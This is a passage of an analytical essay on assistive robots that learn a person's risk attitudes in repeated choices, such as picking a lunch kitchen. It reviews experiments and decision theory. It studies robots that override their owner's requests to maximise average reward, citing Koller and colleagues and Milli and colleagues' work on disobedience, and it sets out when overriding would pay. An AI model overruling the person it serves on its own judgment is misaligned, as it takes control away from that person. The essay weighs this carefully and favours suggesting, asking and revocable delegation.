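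The evidence is divided on how people weight the frequencies they have actually seen, which is the information the robot most needs. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that people underweight rare events and 14 found that they overweight them. Most of the others found weaker overweighting than in described gambles or were inconclusive. The studies differed in how people sampled and how researchers estimated the weights. Koller and colleagues' weighting function may therefore suit some people who learn from experience, but a designer has no good reason to give every robot the same one.

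#### Recent outcomes

The human modelled by Koller and colleagues also weights every past outcome equally, whereas real people often give more weight to recent ones. In the 2004 experiment, the average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, while those in the first half predicted only 59 per cent. Wulff and colleagues found this recency effect across studies in which people decided when to stop sampling, but not in studies in which the experimenter set the number of draws.

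A standard model of learning shows how much the order could matter. After each payoff r, the person moves their estimate V of the arm's value part of the way towards it:

$$V\leftarrow V+a\,(r-V).$$

The learning rate a is between 0 and 1. Suppose an owner has a = 0.3 and at first expects 6 points from the risky kitchen. Five excellent meals followed by five inedible ones leave the estimate at 1.8 points, while the same meals in reverse order leave it at 10.2. Koller and colleagues' model gives both sequences the same perceived value. A robot that saw each outcome could easily keep track of the order, but it would need to know how quickly older meals lose weight in the owner's estimate. The learning-rate model does not fully explain recency. Wulff and colleagues point out that it also predicts a recency effect when the experimenter sets the number of draws, but they found none in that case.

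### The hot stove effect

People may also avoid a risky arm because they stopped trying it after a bad start. Jerker Denrell and James March analysed this in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A person who overrates an arm keeps choosing it and soon discovers the mistake, while a person who underrates it stops choosing it and never does. The remaining errors are therefore mostly pessimistic, and they affect variable arms most because the early payoffs of those arms are more misleading.

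The lunch example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose many owners know that the safe kitchen's lunches are worth 5 points. They all start with the risky kitchen and keep ordering from it as long as its average so far is at least 5. Half of them give up after the first meal because it is inedible. About four in five eventually give up, even though the kitchen averages 6 points and every owner values every meal correctly. An observer who saw only their settled habits might well conclude that most of them were risk-averse.

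For such owners, a robot doesn't need CPT. It can bring more meals from the risky kitchen whatever the owner asks for, like the exploring robot in Chan and colleagues' Proposition 2. After 24 such meals, the kitchen's average would be at least 5 points for 85 per cent of owners. After 100, this would be true for 96 per cent. The improvement is slow because the kitchens differ by only one point on average, while single meals from the risky kitchen can differ from each other by 12.

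Forced sampling would also help the robot tell the two explanations apart. After 100 risky meals, half of them excellent, an owner who had just been unlucky would start asking for the risky kitchen, while Koller and colleagues' simulated human would still ask for the safe one about 73 per cent of the time. Their robot never explores on purpose, so it can't correct a hot-stove error or run this test.

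The experiments on sampled gambles are only weak evidence of the size of the hot stove effect. People chose the 80 per cent chance of 4 points 88 per cent of the time after free sampling, but 63 per cent of the time when every draw counted. The effect would produce a difference in this direction, because a failure matters more when draws count and gives people a reason to stop choosing that gamble. But the 63 per cent also includes early choices, made before people knew the options, so the comparison can't isolate the effect.

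### Unequal learning from good and bad news

Someone may keep trying an arm and still underrate it if disappointments change their estimate more than pleasant surprises do. The learning rule above can represent this with two rates, a₊ for payoffs above the current estimate and a₋ for payoffs below it. If an arm pays H with probability p and L otherwise, the estimate settles around

$$V=\frac{p\,a_+H+(1-p)\,a_-L}{p\,a_++(1-p)\,a_-}.$$

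If the owner gives good and bad news equal weight, their estimate of the risky kitchen settles around its true average of 6. If bad news counts 1.5 times as much as good news, the estimate settles around 4.8, and the owner comes to prefer the safe kitchen. The preference changes once bad news counts more than 1.4 times as much. More meals would not help this owner, because the estimate has already settled too low.

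At even odds, this learner acts almost the same as a person with CPT's median probability weights. The learner treats an excellent meal as if it had a 40 per cent chance, and the CPT person as if it had a 42 per cent chance. But when a prize comes up 10 per cent of the time, the learner acts as if the chance were 7 per cent, and the CPT person as if it were 19 per cent. A robot that had only seen its owner choose between arms with even odds could easily confuse the two, and would then misjudge how the owner felt about unlikely prizes.

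Unequal learning doesn't explain all the 2004 results either. A person whose estimates had settled would need to learn at least 1.07 times as fast from bad news as from good to prefer a sure 3 to a 10 per cent chance of 32, as most samplers did. The same person would need a ratio below 0.93 to prefer a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 to a sure loss of 3, so no single ratio can produce both preferences. However, the students drew too few times for their estimates to settle, so this is an argument against only a simple version of the model.

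### Models trained on human choices

A designer could also train a model directly on human choices instead of choosing between these explanations. In 2025, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar reported that recurrent neural networks with only one to four units often predicted individual choices in reward-learning tasks better than standard cognitive models. The same year, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

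Critics of Centaur object that a model can predict choices well without reproducing the mental processes behind them. A robot might not need a model that reproduces those processes, but it does need one that captures how payoffs affect choices. It could try different payoffs in the model until the predicted requests matched the owner's. This would work only if people responded to meals as they respond to points in an experiment. Good predictions may not be enough, though. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, a program that predicted people's moves fairly well still scored 2.6 per cent at inferring what they wanted. A small network has the advantage that researchers can inspect it and see, for example, whether bad news changes its state more than good news.

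### Drivers and cup towers

The experiments so far involve people choosing alone. Kwon and colleagues tested whether CPT helps a robot predict what people will do. In their first study, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. The chance that the light would turn red was either 5 or 95 per cent. Some questions stated this chance, some conveyed it through the experience of earlier drivers, and others left it unspecified. Some questions also had to be answered within eight seconds.

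Most people stopped in every version, even when the light rarely turned red and accelerating was the better choice on average. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the answers and measured their error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the real ones. They report its logarithm, so lower numbers are better. CPT scored −5.7 on average and the noise model −3.3. If these are natural logarithms, the noise model's typical error was about as large as predicting an even split when 64 per cent of people stop, and CPT's was about as large as predicting an even split when 54 per cent stop. CPT's whole advantage came from the 5 per cent condition, and the two models did equally well when stopping was the better choice.

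The second study was an online survey of 50 people about building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 21. Participants read the payoffs and learned the odds from videos, in which one of five unstable towers stayed up. They overwhelmingly chose the stable tower. The noise model can't predict that more than half of people will choose the option with the lower average payoff, and its score of −1.3 implies that about 85 per cent did. CPT scored −8.7, an almost perfect fit.

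That fit is weaker evidence for CPT than it appears, because Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them. CPT has several adjustable parameters, and the survey produced only one number to match, the share of people who chose the stable tower. Any model that can favour the option with the lower average could have matched it. With the 1992 median parameters, CPT wrongly predicts a preference for the unstable tower, giving it a perceived value of 15.7 against 14.0 for the stable one. The participants saw one success in five videos and neglected that 20 per cent chance, as people often do when they learn odds from a sample.

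A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is a fairer test of prediction. Seventeen people each played two maze games in which rewards depended on which of two grids they were in, one with a 95 per cent chance and the other with a 5 per cent chance. Here the players could see the rewards and knew the odds. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict the moves in the other. CPT predicted significantly better overall. In the game used for prediction, 12 of the 17 gave up a sure 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, worth only 1.25 on average. In another part of the experiment, 15 of the 17 accepted a lower average to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. CPT predicts this mixture of taking long shots and avoiding unlikely losses.

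#### Building with the robot

Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm. Each used ten practice rounds to learn how often the towers fell, then built one tower with a robot that used CPT and one with a robot that modelled people's errors only as noise. Kwon and colleagues encouraged them to earn as many points as possible, but they built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noise-based robot predicted that they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup that the person wanted and had to change course. With the CPT robot, people finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated that robot as more efficient, but their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

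The study shows that better prediction can make a robot less of a nuisance, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were ten participants, six of whom had worked with this robot before. The study gives little support for correcting people's choices. Always building the stable tower loses one point in 21 on average, and a robot that insisted on the unstable tower could easily waste more than that in time. Kwon and colleagues also found that people chose the better of two driving options 93 per cent of the time when the average payoffs were far apart. If people choose wrongly mainly when the options are close, a robot has less to gain from correcting them than Koller and colleagues' strongly biased human would suggest.

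### Advice in a six-armed bandit

Chan and colleagues' robot helps people who are still learning which arm is best. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested something closer to this with real people, although their agents could only give advice. They recruited 52 people online to play 30-pull games with six slot machines, each of which paid between 0 and 4 points with fixed but unknown probabilities. Everyone played once alone and once with each of four agents. In each round, the person picked a machine, saw which one the agent suggested, and then could keep or change their choice.

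The agents differed mainly in how much they explored. Two of them picked a machine at random on some pulls, 10 per cent of the time for one and 90 per cent for the other, and otherwise picked the machine with the best average so far. The third used standard UCB. The fourth used horizon-aware UCB, which reduces the exploration bonus steadily to zero by the last pull. This makes sense in a short game, because information about a machine is worthless when no pulls remain.

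| Player | Average regret over 30 pulls, playing alone |
|---|---|
| Horizon-aware UCB | 22 |
| Standard UCB | 23 |
| People | 23 |
| 10% random agent | 36 |
| 90% random agent | 40 |

People playing alone did about as well as UCB, so on average a robot had less room to improve their results than those of Chan and colleagues' weaker simulated learners. Only the horizon-aware agent improved people's results, and together they did better than either did alone. People had about 6 points less regret with its suggestions than with standard UCB's, although the two algorithms differed by only one point when playing alone. The 10 per cent random agent did much worse than UCB when playing alone, but people did about as well with its advice as with UCB's. An agent's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help someone, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that the best solo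 players do not always make the best teams.

People switched to the agent's suggestion only about once per game, although Pandya and colleagues had expected good advice to work by changing people's minds. The advice mostly affected later choices. When people played alone, they took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the horizon-aware agent would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they saw its suggestions.

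This delayed influence complicates an assistive robot's task. In the models of Chan and colleagues and of Koller and colleagues, the robot affects later proposals only through the payoffs its pulls reveal. A real owner might also treat the robot's choice of kitchen as a recommendation. If the robot kept going to the safe kitchen, the owner might ask for it more often for that reason alone, and the robot would count those requests as further evidence that the safe kitchen was better. To avoid this error, the robot would need to model how its actions influence the owner.

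Pandya and colleagues also sorted people by hand into a group of 21 who tried most machines early and then settled on one or two, and a group of 31 who kept exploring throughout. In the first group, 57 per cent got their best score with the horizon-aware agent, compared with 16 per cent in the second. With the 10 per cent random agent, 7 per cent of the first group got their best score, compared with 39 per cent of the second. People may therefore benefit most from an agent that explores as they do. But each person played only one short game with each agent, so luck strongly influenced which was best. On average, the second group did about equally well with these two agents.

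Language models are a likely source of such advice today, and they may explore much less than people do. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had the since-superseded GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model play two-armed bandits for 100 rounds. When both arms gave a reward 25 per cent of the time, people in an earlier study had divided their choices almost evenly on average. At the least random setting, each language model chose one arm in at least 80 per cent of rounds in 90 to 97 per cent of its games. Which arm it favoured depended largely on early luck and the order in which the prompt listed the arms. When one arm was better, the models usually found it but rarely checked the other again.

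An adviser like this could reinforce a hot-stove error, because it would seldom suggest returning to an arm that had started badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who take such advice might become similarly rigid, but they did not test people paired with models. Their results also suggest that designers should check that a language model explores like a human player before using it as a stand-in for one.

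### When the robot misjudges its partner

Smith and Zhang found, partly through an experiment with people, that teams earn less when the robot expects the wrong attitude to risk from its human partner. In the experiment, which they summarize in the workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues, 38 participants each played seven risky games, chasing targets together with a robot. The experiment also measured trust.

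The mismatched teams' games lasted longer, and the robot predicted its partner less accurately. Participants rated a mismatched robot as less trustworthy on average, and their trust in it fell as the games went on. The summary in the volume shows that a wrong model does harm, but it gives no effect sizes.

Smith and Zhang needed to know each participant's attitude to risk, so they tried to induce it. They told some people that a large penalty was likely and others that a small penalty was unlikely, and excluded eight people whose play did not fit what they had been told. These instructions changed people's beliefs about the game rather than their attitudes to the same odds. Avoiding a risk is sensible for someone who expects a large penalty, and a robot could help them by telling them the true odds. The experiment shows how people react to a robot that misreads their caution, but reveals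 little about people whose caution comes from a distorted view of odds they already know.

### The missing test of overriding

In none of these experiments could a robot overrule people's choices in a repeated bandit to remove a bias. Pandya and colleagues' participants always had the final say, and Kwon and colleagues' robot helped people build the tower they wanted. Smith and Zhang's robot acted alongside a partner and tried to adapt to that person's assumed attitude to risk. The evidence that a robot can raise a person's return by overriding risk-averse requests still comes from Koller and colleagues' simulation.

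A direct test could use small sums of money, so that the experimenters knew the true payoffs while the robot saw only outcome labels. Each participant could play alone, with a CPT robot, with a robot that assumed people's choices were noisy but unbiased, and with one that usually followed the most frequent request but occasionally explored. The exploring robot would be an especially useful comparison because, if people stopped avoiding the better arm once they had seen enough of it, the CPT robot would have no bias left to correct.

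## Whether risk aversion should be corrected

Kwon et al. and Koller et al. give their robots much the same model of a cautious person, but for opposite purposes. When Kwon et al.'s robot predicts that its partner will build the stable tower, it reaches for a cup that helps build it. A robot designed like Koller et al.'s would try to work out which tower gives the higher reward on average and build that one, regardless of which tower its partner wanted.

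Both papers call the cautious choice suboptimal. A robot that predicts and helps can do so whether or not the choice is a mistake, but a robot that overrides has to assume that the person wants the highest average payoff and fails to pursue it. Oddly, Koller and colleagues' robot overrides the person's choice even though it has to guess the payoffs, while Kwon and colleagues' robot knows them and doesn't intervene in the choice.

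### What the reward measures

Correcting risk aversion is easiest to justify when the reward already measures everything that matters to the person. If an inedible lunch scores 0 points of satisfaction, that score includes the hunger and the disappointment. An owner who marks the risky kitchen down again for the disappointment counts it twice, and so loses a point per lunch. The chance of bad luck is also a weak reason to avoid that kitchen, since luck averages out over hundreds of lunches.

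The case for correcting risk aversion is much weaker when the reward is money. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn from the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Alice prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. If the prize were $110, a robot that maximised average dollars would take the coin flip and leave Alice without a ticket half the time. Alice's preference isn't a bias, because the second $50 is worth less to her than the first. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, allows for this by averaging the value of the money to her rather than the dollar amounts.

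Koller and colleagues' robot treats the whole curve of the value function as distortion and inverts it. If the curve instead describes what the payoffs are worth to the person, the robot should keep the perceived values and discard only the distorted probabilities. In the example with a sure 4 and an even chance of 10, it would then choose the safe arm. The robot's choice of arm therefore depends on what the designer thinks the points stand for.

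### Small stakes

Diminishing value is a good reason for caution about a house or a pension, but a poor one for caution about small sums. The economist Matthew Rabin showed this in 2000 with a calibration argument, which works out what a refusal of a small bet would imply about large ones. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, and would do so at any level of wealth. If U(w) is the value of having wealth w, the refusal means that

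$$U(w+11)-U(w)\;\le\;U(w)-U(w-10).$$

If a person would refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 at any level of wealth, the next 11 dollars are always worth no more to them than the last 10, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. If the value of an extra dollar never rises with wealth, it must then fall to at most 10/11 of its previous level with every $21 the person gains. After gaining $1,050, the person would value an extra dollar less than 1 per cent as much as before. Rabin showed that such a person would refuse any even bet that risked $100, however large the prize. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something other than the diminishing value of wealth must explain why people refuse the small bet.

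One reply is that people may value the income from a bet separately from their wealth. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, attributes this reply to James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argued that expected utility of income avoids the problem. The reply suits the lunch example fairly well, because nobody can save extra satisfaction from one lunch for a bad day. With money, however, someone's attitude to a bet can then depend on what they count as income, even if they end up with the same amount.

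Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, tested the possible explanations on 77 students in Rotterdam, 88 per cent of whom refused an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10. Probability weighting could explain this, since someone who gives the even chance of winning a weight below 10/21 would refuse the bet even if their utility were linear in money. The experimenters therefore measured how each student weighted probabilities and raised the chance of winning to compensate, to 63 per cent on average, but 74 per cent of the students still refused.

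The experimenters then described the same choice in two ways. Students could end up with €11 for sure or take a bet that would leave them with €22 or €1. When the worse result was described as a loss of €10, 78 per cent took the sure amount, compared with 62 per cent when every result was described as a gain. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that the refusals to bet come from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

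A preference that changes with the description of the same outcomes is hard to defend, which helps the case for correction. But the change doesn't show which description leads people to make the mistake. Most students still chose the sure amount when nothing looked like a loss, although that majority was not statistically significant.

### Caution about satisfaction itself

Buchak defends a kind of caution that doesn't depend on diminishing value. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first but would still rather have $50 for certain than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can describe Bob's preference only by wrongly treating the second $50 as worth less to him. Buchak argues that a rational person has to settle how much they value each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how far they will risk a worse outcome for the chance of a better one. Expected utility theory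 allows only one answer to the last of these.

Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, represents that answer by a risk function r. For a gamble that gives the better outcome with probability p,

$$\mathrm{REU}=u_{\text{low}}+r(p)\,\bigl(u_{\text{high}}-u_{\text{low}}\bigr).$$

The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary average. With Buchak's example of a cautious function, r(p) = p², the 50% chance of an excellent lunch has a weight of 0.25, so the risky kitchen is worth 3 points and the owner prefers the safe kitchen's 5. The points measure satisfaction, so the owner is not counting disappointment twice. The owner cares about how the good and bad lunches are spread, as well as about each lunch.

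CPT uses the same formula when there are no losses, with its weighting function in place of r, but it treats losses separately. Koller and colleagues' simulated human gives an even chance a weight of about 0.35, which is less cautious than Buchak's example. If the square root of each payoff is what the payoff is worth to this human, its choices among gains would therefore be rational by Buchak's standard, apart from random errors and exploration.

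Buchak's view is contested, but *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) lists it as one of the two most prominent risk-sensitive decision theories among philosophers. It doesn't easily avoid calibration arguments, though, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

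### Many lunches

A more direct objection for an assistive bandit is that the person makes the same choice hundreds of times. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused one such bet but said he would accept a hundred. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma, 2019) shows that someone with Buchak's function r(p) = p² would also refuse one bet and accept a hundred, and would accept as few as three if they were offered together.

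The same happens with lunches. If an owner with this function judged the total from a series of risky lunches, each would be worth as much as a sure lunch with the following score:

| Risky lunches judged together | Equivalent sure score per lunch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 4.13 |
| 12 | 5.03 |
| 50 | 5.52 |
| 300 | 5.80 |

The owner prefers the risky kitchen to the safe one when there are 12 or more lunches. Thoma argues that this undermines Buchak's defence of everyday caution, since nearly all small risks belong to a long series of similar ones. Someone who considers the whole series and then sticks to the best plan, which philosophers call resolute choice, will act almost like a person who maximises the average. Thoma's examples include a daily choice between a reliably bland lunch and one that is either great or unpleasant.

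Wilkinson replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that the two ways of choosing still differ in several important cases. One is when the options have the same average. If excellent meals scored 10 points instead of 12, both kitchens would average 5, and a cautious owner could choose the safe one without lowering the average. A risk-averse person can also still choose differently when few choices remain, when the stakes are unusually high, or when their aversion to risk takes certain forms. For example, an owner who cares only about the worst possible total will always choose the safe kitchen, because the other could serve 300 inedible meals in a row.

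The lunch example has none of these features, at least for an owner with r(p) = p² and many lunches ahead. For this owner the long-run argument supports going to the risky kitchen, but it doesn't follow that the robot should do so against the owner's requests. An owner who considers each day afresh will keep ordering the safe lunch, even though they would prefer 300 risky lunches to 300 safe ones. Thoma points out that such a person would give something up to commit themselves in advance. By the figures in the table, this owner would give up as many as 241 points over the 300 lunches to have the robot hold them to the risky plan. If they made that arrangement, a robot that ignored the daily requests would be doing what the owner had asked.

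### Is there a true preference underneath?

Without such an instruction, a robot that overrides requests has to claim to know what the person really wants. Economists face the same problem when they judge policies for people who choose inconsistently. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a welfare criterion based only on choices. Roughly, x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that no other criterion can rank more options without ever overruling choice.

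By this criterion, a student who takes the sure €11 under one description and the bet under the other has no clear preference between them. Neither does an owner who orders from the safe kitchen each day but would choose the risky one for the whole year. But if the owner chose the safe kitchen under every description and for every number of lunches, that kitchen would count as better for them despite its lower average. The criterion would never permit Koller and colleagues' robot to override that owner.

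Read literally, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is too cautious to rank the kitchens for an owner who asks for the safe lunch 73 per cent of the time, because the owner sometimes chooses each one. This is so even if all the variation is random error. Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, such as setting aside choices that rest on a clear mistake. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the basic version is attractive because it needs no "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about the objectives behind a choice. Koller and colleagues' robot does need such an assumption, because watching requests can't separate the curvature the robot removes from the payoffs.

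In a 2016 article, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to attempts to recover the preferences people would have if they reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. Someone who made no reasoning errors might still have preferences that depend on context. The objection applies more to refinements of Bernheim and Rangel's criterion that discard choices as mistaken than to the basic criterion, which doesn't try to reconstruct underlying preferences.

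Koller and colleagues gave their simulated human true payoffs and a goal of maximising them, then applied CPT to both. The simulated human therefore contains a rational agent, and the robot's task of removing CPT's effects has a correct answer. A real owner who dreads inedible lunches may have no separate, calmer valuation for the robot to find.

I find no need for an inner agent, though, to call some choices mistaken.

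An owner who misremembers how many of the meals were inedible has a fact wrong and would probably welcome the correct figure. The objection to correcting the owner is strongest when the owner knows the record and still minds the bad meals more than their effect on the average would justify, which is the case Koller and colleagues set out to correct.

### Obedience and performance

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures what a robot gains by disobeying. In each round of its model, the robot decides whether to follow an order from a human who knows the reward. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with following every order.

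If the robot's assumptions are right, the best robot never has a negative advantage in any round over one that always obeys, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns what the human wants, it comes to follow only optimal orders. People who make more errors eventually gain more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn from them because their orders are less informative.

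These results assume that the errors are random. For the owner who asks for the safe lunch 73 per cent of the time, the advantage depends on whether the caution is a mistake. Suppose that the risky kitchen is better by a point if it is, and the safe kitchen is better by a point if it isn't:

| Robot | Requests followed | Advantage per lunch if caution is a mistake | Advantage per lunch if caution is right |
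|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every request | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to the safe kitchen | 73% | −0.27 | +0.27 |
| Always goes to the risky kitchen | 27% | +0.73 | −0.73 |

If wrongly overruling the owner is as bad as wrongly deferring to them, the robot should override the owner's caution only when that caution is more likely than not to be a mistake. If wrongly overruling them is three times as bad, the robot should be at least 75 per cent sure that the caution is a mistake.

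Milli and colleagues also study robots with wrong assumptions. If a robot picks the preferences that make the human's orders most probable, misjudging the amount of random error doesn't change its actions, because the mistake only rescales its estimates. This doesn't protect it against a bias that reverses the ranking of the kitchens. More seriously, a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys too little, and can do worse than one that follows every order. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it would with the true model, but eventually gains the full advantage over always obeying.

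The robot's model of what its owner values could be missing reliability. If the owner values knowing that lunch will be edible, a robot that considers only average satisfaction will wrongly overrule them. Adding reliability to the model would prevent this, but the robot could then treat a real bias as a preference, since a taste for reliability and a distorted view of risk can lead to the same requests. It would then tend to obey, and Milli and colleagues think designers should err on that side for now.

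They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model would have led it to follow each order given that order alone. If the model fails too often, the robot keeps obeying. This worked when the human chose among ten actions with ten features each. The test would reveal little about two kitchens, because either kitchen can be the better one under some set of meal values.

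### Showing, suggesting and asking

A robot can also try to change the request instead of ignoring it. The mildest way is to show the owner the record of past meals. This helps someone who has forgotten how often the risky kitchen did well, but not Koller and colleagues' simulated human, who already has an accurate record. The robot also can't show the owner average satisfaction unless it knows what the meals are worth to the owner.

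The assistant can show the owner that a year of lunches would mean 300 decent ones from one kitchen, or about 150 excellent and 150 inedible ones from the other. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found in 1999 that people were more willing to accept a repeated gamble after seeing the distribution of its total outcomes. An owner who values reliability can still choose the safe lunch after seeing this comparison.

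A suggestion goes further, because the robot has to judge which kitchen is better. If it judges wrongly, the owner can refuse, so the error does much less harm than a wrong override. The people in Pandya and colleagues' bandit experiment rarely switched immediately, but good suggestions influenced what they tried later. A refusal is also informative, because an owner who declines after dozens of meals from the risky kitchen is unlikely to do so from inexperience. The refusal could still reflect either a bias or a taste.

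The robot can ask questions to get information that daily requests don't contain. It could ask the owner to score each meal, which would help separate the value of the meals from the owner's attitude to risk. It could also present the same choice in several ways, for one lunch and for 300, and with an inedible meal described as a loss or as the absence of a gain. Under a rule similar to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the robot would override the daily requests only if the owner chose the risky kitchen in every version.

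These methods will leave some mistakes uncorrected, so whether they beat overriding depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose that asking persuades half of the mistaken owners to hand over the choice and has no effect on the others. With the payoffs in the table above, asking gains more than overriding everyone unless more than two thirds of cautious owners are mistaken. No experiment has measured what share of cautious owners are mistaken.

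An owner who has handed over the choice still needs a way to take it back. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong too, so people should not always accept their refusals. The lunch robot's owner could give it a standing instruction to ignore daily requests and have a separate command that cancels that instruction.
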